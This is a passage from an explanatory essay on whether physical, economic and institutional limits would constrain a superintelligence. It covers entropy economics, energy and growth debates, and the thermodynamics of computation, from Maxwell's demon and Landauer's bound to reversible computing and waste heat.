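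Other delays would remain. Researchers would still have to wait five years to see a side effect that takes five years to appear, unless they could predict it by other means, which the complexity of the body makes hard. Volunteers would still have to agree to take part, and regulators would have to accept the evidence. These delays have little to do with physical law. If thinking takes four years of a ten-year project and AI eliminates those four years, the project still takes six.

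Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. In a footnote in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. In another discussion of the same title, a critic asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. The HIV example partly supports this objection. Amodei himself expected AI to get around many obstacles over time, though never physical laws. His factors are therefore better evidence about the early years of superintelligence than about its final limits.

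They also differ in how they respond to intelligence. In many hard computing problems, the work grows very quickly with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that this does not make AI weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward. A chess player, for example, can win by seeing only slightly further than an opponent. Intelligence may help less with politics. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* gives the example of American healthcare, where people have proposed creative reforms for decades but political will is lacking.

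### Could unknown physics move the limits?

All these upper bounds rest on known physics, which is incomplete. Gurses derives his from physics "as known in 2026", which includes dark matter, whose nature is unknown, and he accepts that a discovery could change them. A believer in complete mastery may therefore expect a superintelligence to find new laws that raise these bounds.

Past discoveries have shown that some supposed limits were too low. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, because he knew of no energy source that could last longer. It has actually shone for about 4.6 billion years, powered by nuclear fusion. Energy was still conserved, but the Sun had a much larger store of it than Thomson knew.

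Some discoveries have shown that physical limits are tighter than they had seemed. Under Newton's laws, a spacecraft that kept accelerating as fast as a falling stone would pass the speed of light after about a year. Einstein's theory of relativity ruled this out in 1905. Until the late 1990s, most cosmologists expected gravity to keep slowing the expansion of the universe, which would have let travellers eventually reach ever more distant galaxies. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, which puts most of the galaxies telescopes can see permanently out of reach.

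Unknown physics makes the limits on technology less certain in both directions, but it is not evidence that they will disappear. Lower bounds on what technology could achieve are more secure, since any new theory must agree with the experiments that the old one passed. Steam engines kept working after relativity, and a design that relies only on well-tested physics should also work under the next theory. Upper bounds are less secure, because one unknown source of energy could raise them. If that source were also finite, there would still be a limit, though a higher one.

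## The case that limits would bind early

The ceilings that Gurses and Bostrom describe lie far above anything people can do today. On the early-limits view, energy, materials, institutions or complexity would stop growth long before technology came near those ceilings. Some holders of this view doubt that a Singularity will happen. Others accept that it will, but think it would reach the limits sooner because it would use resources faster.

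### Entropy and the economy

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave the view its physical basis in his 1971 book *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process*. He argued that production turns low-entropy resources, such as coal and rich ore, into high-entropy waste, such as ash, rust and diffuse heat. According to Iglesias's (2013) summary of the book, a slow, steady environmental degradation underlies every market, and no amount of recycling can reverse it.

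*Energy And Economic Myths* (Georgescu-Roegen, 1975) argues against the hope that technology would get around these limits. A catalyst that split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen could not provide unlimited fuel, as some people had imagined, because a catalyst only speeds up a reaction, and burning the hydrogen releases no more free energy than it takes to split the water.

He also rejected the argument, which Andreessen later revived, that technology will always solve material problems because it always has. Efficiency can improve every year and still approach a ceiling. If the material needed for each product fell by a fixed percentage every year forever, production would eventually need almost no material. One material can often replace another, as aluminium has replaced copper in many uses, but the replacement also comes from a finite Earth. Nothing can replace phosphorus in living things.

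Unlike most critics of growth, Georgescu-Roegen thought that even an economy of constant size must eventually end. If the Earth's crust holds a stock S of accessible resources and each person uses an amount s per year, the stock can support at most S/s person-years of life. If S is 1,000 billion tonnes and s is one tonne, the stock would last eight billion people 125 years. This calculation leaves out sunlight, which keeps arriving regardless of past use. It also assumes that people cannot recycle any of the resources they use.

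### Can people recycle everything?

The second law doesn't rule out complete recycling, because the Earth is not an isolated system. Georgescu-Roegen later proposed a separate principle for matter, which he called a fourth law of thermodynamics. He held that a system that exchanges energy but no matter with its surroundings cannot keep working at a constant rate forever, because its materials gradually scatter beyond recovery. Mayumi (2009), in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*, describes the dispute behind this proposal. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had written in 1972 that almost any waste could be recycled, and Georgescu-Roegen answered that people scatter vital elements just by eating food far from the farm that grew it.

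Physicists have not adopted the fourth law. The standard objection is that the Sun supplies free energy from outside, and with enough of it people can gather scattered atoms again. *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (Ayres, 1999) concluded that the second law does not prevent an industrial society from recycling everything. Living things are a counterexample to the fourth law, since they have reused the same carbon for billions of years.

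Extracting copper from seawater might take a lot of energy. About five million tonnes of seawater contain only one kilogram of copper. The least work needed to separate a dissolved substance is RT ln(1/x) per mole, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the share of particles that belong to the substance. For a kilogram of copper this comes to about 0.25 kilowatt-hours, but lifting all that water by one metre would take almost 14,000 kilowatt-hours. Engineers might avoid most of this by letting ocean currents carry the water past an absorbent material.

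Ayres added that a stable recycling economy needs a large stockpile of inactive material as well as an outside source of energy. Suppose an economy scatters ten tonnes of a metal every year, and recyclers can recover 1 percent of the scattered stock each year. The stock will grow toward 1,000 tonnes, the level at which recovery matches the loss.

Romeiro and Sá Earp (2012) argue in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* that every round of production and recycling must leave some residue, since a process that left none would be a perpetual motion machine, and that this residue damages ecosystems. The first claim fails for a process that runs on sunlight. The second is more serious, because 1,000 tonnes of scattered metal could poison a river system even if recyclers would eventually recover every atom.

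A weaker form of the 1971 argument therefore still holds. Making, repairing and recycling things all use up free energy, so a civilisation with very good technology could turn most material shortages into a single shortage of energy.

### Can an economy outgrow its energy supply?

The physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that a limit on energy would also limit the economy. He starts from the premise that energy use on Earth must stop growing within a few centuries, if only because of waste heat. Greater efficiency would then allow only a little more economic growth. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

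Once the use of physical resources stops growing, any further economic growth would have to come from activities that use few of them, such as counselling or trading art. Murphy supposes that half the economy depends on physical resources at that point, and that the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. The physical share would fall to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, although nobody could increase their production.

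Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that people will always spend some minimum share of their income on necessities, and that growth must stop once spending on them falls to that share. If the minimum were 25 percent, for example, the economy could at most double after physical growth ended.

*Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* recounts a dinner at which Murphy put an earlier version of the argument to an economics professor. The professor first said that energy could become arbitrarily cheap, but then agreed that its cost might not fall below 1 percent of GDP. Murphy replied that the other 99 percent then could not grow, because any attempt to do so would only push up energy prices and cause inflation.

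Economists have disputed both steps. Noah Smith pointed out on his blog Noahpinion that air is finite, essential and almost free, yet nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who tried would drive up the price as they bought, and would probably lose money when they sold. This is a good answer to the story about the single buyer but a weaker one to the claim about prices, because there is more air than people need, whereas Murphy describes an energy supply that people already use in full.

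The economist Robin Hanson showed in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that growth can continue even if energy's share of income never falls. Economists often write the value people get from two inputs as U = E^a × N^(1−a), where E is energy, N is everything else and a is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, energy's share of income is then always a. If a is 0.1 and N grows a thousandfold while E stays fixed, U grows about 500-fold. This is real growth rather than inflation, because people get more value from the same energy.

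The formula assumes that people can replace energy with other things without limit, which may be a poor assumption, at least over short periods. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, puts energy at only about 4 percent of costs in the US national accounts. If *a* were 0.04, losing half of all energy would reduce output by less than 3 percent. Yet when Germany lost its cheap Russian gas in 2022, chemical, glass and metal producers had to cut output, stop production or move elsewhere.

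The disagreement is therefore about how much value people can get from each unit of energy. The professor at Murphy's dinner said that a chef in 400 years might use the same ingredients and energy to make a far more delicious dessert, and that economists would count the improvement as growth. Murphy was unimpressed at the time, but later conceded that quality of life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, perhaps for thousands of years. He doubted only that it could improve by 2 percent a year, and Smith thought this conceded the whole argument.

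Hanson also doubts that quality can keep growing exponentially. At 4 percent a year, value would multiply by a billion in 529 years. Someone who enjoys a virtual world today should then accept a gamble that gives them slightly better than one chance in two billion of getting a virtual world from 529 years later, and otherwise leaves them with a world half as good as their own. Hanson thinks human preferences are nothing like that.

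Murphy's argument gives good reason to expect growth to slow, but it does not show that growth would slow before everyone was comfortable. A steady economy could still provide weak post-scarcity if it were rich enough when it stopped growing.

### Has growth already peaked?

Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) makes a broader case for near-zero growth in the long run. One of its examples is a calculation by Hanson. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy far larger than today's. Growth as fast as today's can therefore last for only a small part of any long history.

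This is little guide to the next century, so Vinding also looks at the historical record. Until the 1960s, growth tended to speed up with each doubling of the world economy. The growth rate reached almost 6 percent around 1965, but three doublings later, in 2012, it was about 3.5 percent. If the decline mirrored the earlier rise, growth would fall to 1 percent by 2082 and 0.13 percent by 2992. Vinding gives this model some weight, but accepts that growth could first rise well above its 1960s level. Even under the model, the world economy would be 32 times larger in 2992 than in 2012.

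One reply is that past slowdowns came while people still did the work. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent, which explains part of the slowdown. People have not had more children as their countries grew richer. If machines could do all the work, however, an economy could use its extra output to build more workers, including more researchers. We can therefore learn little about such an economy from the record since 1965. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), themselves critics of growth, note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low forecasts of AI's economic effect generally leave out machines that can match people at almost every intellectual task.

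Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, answers that machines already help to design better machines. The chipmaker Intel uses its own chips to design the next generation, and this has not produced runaway growth. He argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, so intelligence can explode only if the whole economy does. The Intel example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company still needed human engineers at every stage. Vinding also thought that the rapid growth in computing power for training AI had ended in 2018, but O'Neill and colleagues report that it doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. His point about hardware and energy still stands, though how much shortages would limit growth depends on how quickly machines could build chip plants and power stations.

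### Experiments and adoption

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objected to the idea of a sudden Singularity in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His case rests on two of the limits that Amodei later listed, slow experiments and missing data. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by thinking about what scientists already know. Simulations offer limited help because they run faster than life by leaving things out, and only experiments can show whether they left out something important.

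AI's record in 2026 fits this argument quite well. Its most dramatic successes came in mathematics, where researchers need no laboratory. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. But AI also got more out of existing observations. AFP reported in November that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Kelly's argument is strongest where the data do not exist, and nobody knows how many discoveries can still be made from existing data.

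In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them, each with its own speed limit. Electric motors brought factories little benefit while owners just put them where the steam engine had stood. The large gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in a hospital.

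Evidence from 2026 on the adoption of AI supports the case that limits would bind early. In a Gallup survey, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. But the advances in mathematics show that AI can transform a field very quickly when results are easy to check and using it doesn't require reorganising a factory.

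Both arguments are mainly about speed, since Kelly's experiments would eventually produce results and firms did eventually redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the adopters are human organisations. A superintelligence that could found and run its own companies would not have to wait for existing ones to change, though it would still need customers, permits and land.

### Limits after superintelligence

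The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that limits could bind early even if superintelligence arrives. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines that developers have solved the technical side of the alignment problem and that technology is extremely advanced. He agrees that minerals scattered in the environment could be recovered by using energy, and that substitutes might replace scarce biological resources. Energy would then be the main limit. He expects the limits to loosen at first, but writes that "this bonus could be exhausted soon" if growth speeds up a lot.

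Murphy's figures imply that energy use could grow roughly ten-thousandfold before its waste heat rivaled the heat of sunlight. At 2.3 percent growth a year, that would take about 400 years. If energy use doubled every six months, it would take less than seven years.

Greater efficiency might not slow the rise. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, because coal became worth using for more purposes. Pueyo expects a similar rebound, and severe damage to ecosystems, if firms keep competing to grow.

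A limit that arrives early can still be high. Five times today's energy use, shared equally, would give everyone slightly more than the average American uses now. Pueyo mainly worries that people might not get such a share. Bostrom argued that even a tiny fraction of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that most of the growth might be in virtual goods, while food and other essentials remained limited and machines competed for the same resources. Hanson's formula shows how people's share of energy could shrink. If the economy grew 500-fold on a fixed energy supply, the price of energy would rise 500-fold relative to goods in general. Someone whose income rose only tenfold could afford a fiftieth as much energy as before.

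Pueyo also doubts that the owners of the machines would be safe. Firms grow by retaining what remains of their output after wages, payments to owners, wear and tear, and taxes, so competition would favour firms that paid people as little as possible. Automated firms might eventually have no human owners, and they would produce mainly for one another.

This outcome depends on the rules firms compete under, so it is a much less certain limit than the second law. Governments could tax the firms or reserve resources for people, although Pueyo thinks this would be hard once markets and machines made most decisions. He therefore wants societies to abandon growth as a goal before superintelligence arrives. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, which would stop efficiency gains from raising consumption.

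## Can intelligence get around the second law?

The arguments about growth assume that the second law of thermodynamics holds, but the literal claim about entropy is that a clever enough mind could escape it. The best argument for this claim is more than 150 years old, and it holds that knowledge alone would be enough.

In a letter of 1867, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas at a single temperature, divided by a wall with a tiny door. Some of the molecules move faster than others. A very small, observant being at the door lets only fast molecules pass to the right and only slow ones to the left, so the right side grows hot and the left side cold. If the door moves without friction, the being does no work on the gas, yet an engine could run on the temperature difference. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025)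 recounts that Lord Kelvin later named this being a "demon", and also describes a less capable demon that notices only the direction in which each molecule is moving and builds up a difference in pressure.

Maxwell's demon would separate hot from cold using only information, without the motor a refrigerator needs. If the demon could work, a ship could run on heat from the sea, and a superintelligence would be well suited to the demon's job.

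An unthinking mechanism cannot take the demon's place. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski pointed out that a trapdoor light enough for one molecule to push open would flap at random from its own heat, letting molecules through in both directions. If there is a way around the second law, it has to come from observing the molecules and acting on that information.

### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule, which makes it possible to calculate what a piece of knowledge is worth. His engine works as follows:

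1. A box holds one molecule. The walls stay at temperature T, and the molecule exchanges energy with them as it bounces around.
2. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
3. The demon checks which half the molecule is in. The answer, left or right, is one bit of information.
4. The demon attaches a weight so that the molecule lifts it while pushing the partition towards the empty half. The molecule loses a little energy with each push and regains it from the walls.
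5. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon removes it, and the molecule has the whole box to itself again.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change in volume, as the space grows from half the box to all of it, gives the work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. All of it comes from the heat of surroundings at one temperature, which the second law rules out.

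*A Demon that remembers* (2026) notes that if the demon is wrong about the molecule's position, the engine uses up work instead of supplying it. A demon that is right nine times out of ten can get at most about 53 percent of kT ln 2 per cycle on average, even if it allows for its errors optimally.

One might object that the laws of heat describe vast numbers of molecules and don't apply to an engine with only one. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues answer that linking many such engines together would even out the fluctuations. In quantum mechanics, inserting the partition takes work because it squeezes the molecule into a smaller space, but a full quantum calculation still gives kT ln 2 for the whole cycle.

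### Why forgetting costs heat

Szilard thought the measurement must produce enough entropy to save the second law. But *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) points out that he inferred this from the law itself and gave no specific physical explanation. The accepted answer came later from work on computers.

After the engine's five steps, the molecule and the box are back where they began, but the demon's memory still holds a record of "left" or "right". To repeat the cycle indefinitely with a finite memory, the demon has to clear that record. Clearing it releases at least a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961.

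A memory that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1 has two possible arrangements, so by the formula S = k ln W its entropy is k ln 2. A reset puts it in state 0 whatever its previous state, which leaves one arrangement and an entropy of k ln 1, or zero. Since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

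This is the amount the demon gained from its bit. As *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a demon can in principle measure without doing any work, so erasure is the step that unavoidably requires it. At best, the demon returns to the surroundings exactly the heat it took from them, and in practice it returns more.

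The minimum energy for erasing a bit, kT ln 2, applies when the bit is random and its two states are alike. A machine that already holds a second copy of a bit can use it to reset the first with no minimum energy use. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes memories with two unequal states, in which an erasure can take less than kT ln 2. Moving a particle from a narrow space to a wide one increases the memory's own disorder, which offsets the lower energy use.

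This derivation assumes the second law, so it cannot independently show that the law holds against the demon. *Maxwell's Demon* cites the philosopher John Norton's argument that bringing in information theory was counterproductive. Norton does not think demons can work, and the argument is over why they fail.

A better argument starts from the fact that, in both classical and quantum mechanics, two different detailed states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. A reset turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so the difference between them must be preserved in the motions of the surrounding molecules. The reset therefore increases the number of possible motions in the surroundings, which means it increases their entropy. A more intelligent demon faces the same restriction, because its brain or computer is also made of matter.

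Erasing memory releases heat, which a demon could put off by never erasing anything. It would then need a supply of blank memory, which it would use up like fuel. If the demon filled a one-terabyte drive with facts about molecules at room temperature, it could gain at most 23 billionths of a joule, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about two millimetres.

### Building the demon

Physicists have since built working versions of the demon. In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate in liquid. The beads could rotate, and the surrounding molecules jostled them at random. Electric fields gave the rotation an energy profile like a spiral staircase, so the beads tended to turn downhill.

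A camera recorded the beads' angle every 44 milliseconds. If random jostling had carried them to a favourable position, a computer shifted the electric field 1.1 milliseconds later to stop them slipping back. The beads climbed the staircase, gaining more free energy than the work the field did on them.

Each cycle supplied about 0.32 bits of information, which could yield at most 0.22 kT of energy. The beads gained 0.062 kT more than the work done on them, or 28 percent of that maximum. Toyabe and colleagues stressed that the second law holds once the demon is included, since their demon was ordinary laboratory equipment. The beads gained energy at a rate of about 6 × 10^-21 watts, and a desktop computer drawing 100 watts uses more than 10^22 times as much.

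Later experiments have come closer to Szilard's design. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe one that used an extra electron on a pair of metal islands instead of a molecule in a box. In another, a microwave cavity served as the demon's memory, so the experimenters could track both the memory and the system it controlled.

### Measuring the cost of erasure

A French group was the first to measure the heat from erasing a single bit, as Johnston (2012) reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy*. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) is the group's full account. The group used a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water, as the memory. A laser beam jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two traps about a micrometre apart. The bead stood for 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right.

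At full laser power, the bead would stay in its trap for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, the physicists turned the laser down, which lowered the barrier between the traps. They then moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead to the left, whichever side it had started on, and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times and used the bead's path to calculate the heat.

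Slower erasures released less heat. In the runs that ended in the correct trap, the average heat was about (0.69 + 8.15/t) kT, where t is how many seconds the water pushed the bead. At 10 seconds this gives about 1.5 kT. When the physicists estimated the limit for very slow erasure from the data, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.693 kT.

The bound applies only to the average heat released across runs. Some runs released less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat, because random jostling happened to push the bead the right way.

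More recently, physicists also got the average energy needed for erasure below the Landauer bound. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used a tiny vibrating beam as a memory. An electronic controller tracked the beam and switched an electric force each time it crossed the midpoint, which created two artificial traps. Slow erasure required exactly the Landauer bound. When the controller switched slightly late, the average energy fell to 78 percent of the bound.

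The delay made the beam give up some energy at every crossing, so it behaved as though its surroundings were colder. To apply the delay correctly, the controller had to store which side the beam had come from. Dago and Bellon describe this as a Maxwell's demon hidden in the feedback loop. With a very long delay, the measured energy use would fall to zero, but the controller would still hold the bit, and erasing it there would take exactly the missing kT ln 2. Counting only the beam's energy would therefore make the second law appear to fail.

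### How far present chips are from the bound

Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested the kind of cell that most computers use for main memory, rather than a laboratory bead or beam. Such a cell stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor. Their silicon cell let them count single electrons at 300 kelvin. They ran 1,998 cycles, and the cell released more heat than the bound however slowly they erased it.

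The bead in the French experiment could rest in either of two traps, but a capacitor has only one resting state. A stored bit is therefore like a ball held on a slope, and releasing it wastes energy even if every later step is gentle. NTT (2026), the Japanese company where the team works, notes that engineers had usually attributed the excess heat to high speed and the surrounding circuits.

In a follow-up, *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) calculated how much energy this design uses. By their formula for large capacitors, erasing with an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 7 times the bound, and erasing with an error rate of one in 10^15 takes about 45 times the bound. Much smaller capacitors or lower temperatures would bring the cell close to the bound, but the stored signal would shrink to about one electron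 and be harder to read.

A working chip uses far more energy than this. Gurses puts one switching event in a modern high-performance logic gate at 0.65 × 10^-15 joules. Supplying that electricity takes about 2.3 times as much primary energy, which is the energy in fuel, sunlight or wind before conversion. The total is about 1.5 × 10^-15 joules, or 520,000 times the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin. Published figures for switching energy vary, and would put the ratio anywhere from about 26,000 to 2.4 million.

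Most of this gap is a matter of engineering. Chips charge and discharge their wires and transistors quickly, at voltages high enough to overcome random noise, and lose that energy as heat each time. Working more slowly often saves energy, but not always. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) found that one common type of memory has an ideal erasure time, because it uses power just to hold its state. If an erasure takes too long, holding the state uses more energy than the slower erasure saves.

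Living cells show that much better efficiency is possible. By Gurses's figures, the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, uses about 32 times as much energy as the bound requires for each bit of the genetic instructions it carries out. Including the energy needed to make the protein's building blocks would raise that figure about sevenfold. But ribosomes are slow, adding at most about 20 building blocks a second, whereas a logic gate can switch billions of times a second.

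Humanity's total energy supply averaged 1.9 × 10^13 watts in 2025. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer bound for erasing a random bit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so that much power could erase at most about 6.6 × 10^33 bits a second. At the energy a switching event uses today, the same power could drive about 1.3 × 10^28 switching events a second. A superintelligence could therefore make computing hundreds of thousands of times more efficient without violating the second law.

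The bound also applies to repairs, since putting a stray atom back in its place is like resetting a memory. If the atom could be in any of a billion equally likely places, the repair removes about 30 bits of disorder and takes at least 9 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature. At that rate, putting back every atom in a kilogram of carbon would take about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a kettle uses in half an hour. A real repair would take far more energy, but the second law itself is little obstacle to keeping things in good order while people have a supply of energy.

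### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and Bennett showed that a computer can work without erasing any. Ordinary logic, however, erases information constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the three other inputs. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and only 0.81 come out, so each operation loses about 1.19 bits.

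A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

Storing all these extra bits would soon fill the memory, and erasing them would again dissipate energy as heat. In Bennett's solution, the computer first runs the calculation forwards and records every step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing it.

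Reversible logic has no minimum heat per step, but it needs more memory and time than ordinary logic. Suppose a long calculation has 1,024 equal parts, and the computer saves its state after each one. Running forwards and then backwards takes about twice as long as an ordinary calculation and needs space for about 1,024 saved states. Bennett later found a way to clear saved states during the calculation by repeating parts of the work. The computer then needs space for only about 11 states, but it has to run 59,049 parts instead of about 2,000.

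A reversible computer also has to run slowly. Charging a capacitor gradually wastes less energy than charging it suddenly, and taking ten times as long cuts the waste per operation about tenfold. The computer would then need ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second. In ordinary chips, leaking current limits how much energy slowing down can save, since it wastes energy for as long as the calculation lasts.

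A molecular-scale computer that dissipates almost nothing has little to push it forwards. According to a relation that Gurses gives, a step that releases 0.1 kT runs forwards only about 1.1 times as often as backwards, so the machine makes a net advance of one step in every 20 moves. Random disturbances also cause errors, and correcting them produces unwanted bits that the machine must eventually erase.

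Reversible chips are at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a silicon test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits used, but the chip was a small demonstration and could not replace an ordinary processor.

If the engineering works, a superintelligence could do far more thinking per joule than the Landauer bound seems to allow. But it could not do so forever while learning about the world, because new observations add information that it cannot remove by running its computations backwards. If its memory is finite, it must eventually erase some information, which dissipates energy as heat.

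### Fluctuations and colder surroundings

Entropy does fall briefly by chance, as it did in some of the French group's runs. These fluctuations are exceptions to the second law in its strictest form, but they can't provide a lasting supply of energy. The Jarzynski equality, a mathematical relation that covers them, limits how often large ones occur. The chance of gaining 10 kT more free energy than the work put in is at most about 1 in 22,000. For a whole joule at room temperature, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, it is less than 1 in 10^(10^20), a number with a hundred million trillion zeros. Small fluctuations are common, but catching them requires watching for them, as the demon does, and is subject to the same thermodynamic limits.

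A more practical approach is to compute somewhere cold, since the Landauer bound is proportional to temperature. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, used an oscillating force to push a tiny magnetic whirlpool back and forth between two resting places in a superconducting film at 4.2 kelvin. They measured as little as four times the bound in work per cycle. The oscillating force could not erase a bit, so they simulated erasure and found that it would require less than ten times the bound in work.

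Refrigeration cancels the gain. An ideal refrigerator moving that heat from 4.2 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin would release about 71 times as much heat there, which is again four times the bound at that temperature. Gurses gives the general rule that the minimum depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves, however cold the chip is.

Naturally cold surroundings do allow more computing per joule. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that advanced civilisations might move towards the outer galaxy for this reason. The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the faint microwaves left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. Releasing heat at that temperature would allow 110 times as many bits to be erased per joule as at 300 kelvin.

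However, cold objects radiate very slowly, so they need an enormous surface to release much heat. Gurses calculates that a sphere releasing 10^26 watts at 300 kelvin would have a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres, a little less than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 kelvin the radius would be 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about a quarter of a light year. Quantum effects can also increase the energy needed to erase information. Dunlop, Cerisola and colleagues find in *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* that this extra energy may, in practice, significantly exceed the energy needed because of temperature.

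Using cold surroundings only moves entropy to a place where disposing of it takes less energy. The demon could do the same by running Szilard's engine in a warm room and clearing its memory somewhere cold. It would then extract more work than it used, but it would also be carrying heat from a warm place to a cold one, as an ordinary heat engine does.

### Black holes and unknown physics

Black holes are even colder than the sky. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, one with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin. If a civilisation could dump its waste heat into the hole at that temperature, each erasure would take about 44 million times less energy than if the heat went into the present sky.

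Sending heat into a black hole would not destroy the entropy either. A black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, and the horizon grows when heat falls in. Physicists expect the combined entropy of the horizon and everything outside it never to decrease, and Gurses cites a proof of this for a simplified class of quantum fields. The total entropy the universe can absorb, which is a separate question, determines how long order can last.

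A civilisation might even erase information without using energy. Gurses cites work by Vaccaro and Barnett showing that erasure can use angular momentum, the quantity of rotation in a system, instead. Rather than heating its surroundings, a machine would disorder a store of particles whose spins all pointed the same way. It would use up this store as it worked, and realigning the spins would require moving the entropy somewhere else.

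Undiscovered physics might raise the limits, as the discovery of nuclear fusion raised Thomson's estimate of the Sun's lifetime. According to Gurses, a new source of free energy or a new place to put entropy would leave the second law intact, but a way to erase information without adding entropy to the surroundings would break it.

Breaking the second law would probably take a much stranger discovery than a new fuel. If the argument from mechanics is right, two different detailed states of an isolated system would have to be able to turn into the same state, erasing the information about which one came before. Nobody can rule this out with certainty, but the known laws of motion do not allow it, and greater intelligence does not make it more likely.

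To violate the second law, a machine would have to deliver work indefinitely using only heat from surroundings at a single temperature, and everything inside it, including its memory, would have to return to its starting state after each cycle. In every experiment that has seemed to come close, the missing entropy was in the controller or the laboratory around it.

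## How much energy is there, and how long can order last?

What a superintelligence could do within the second law, and for how long, depends on how much free energy it can collect and how much waste heat it can get rid of. On Earth, it would reach the limit on waste heat long before it ran out of fuel.

### The heat limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or runs a computer. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.22 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, roughly 6,400 times as much, so the warming from waste heat is tiny today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the greenhouse effect people have added.

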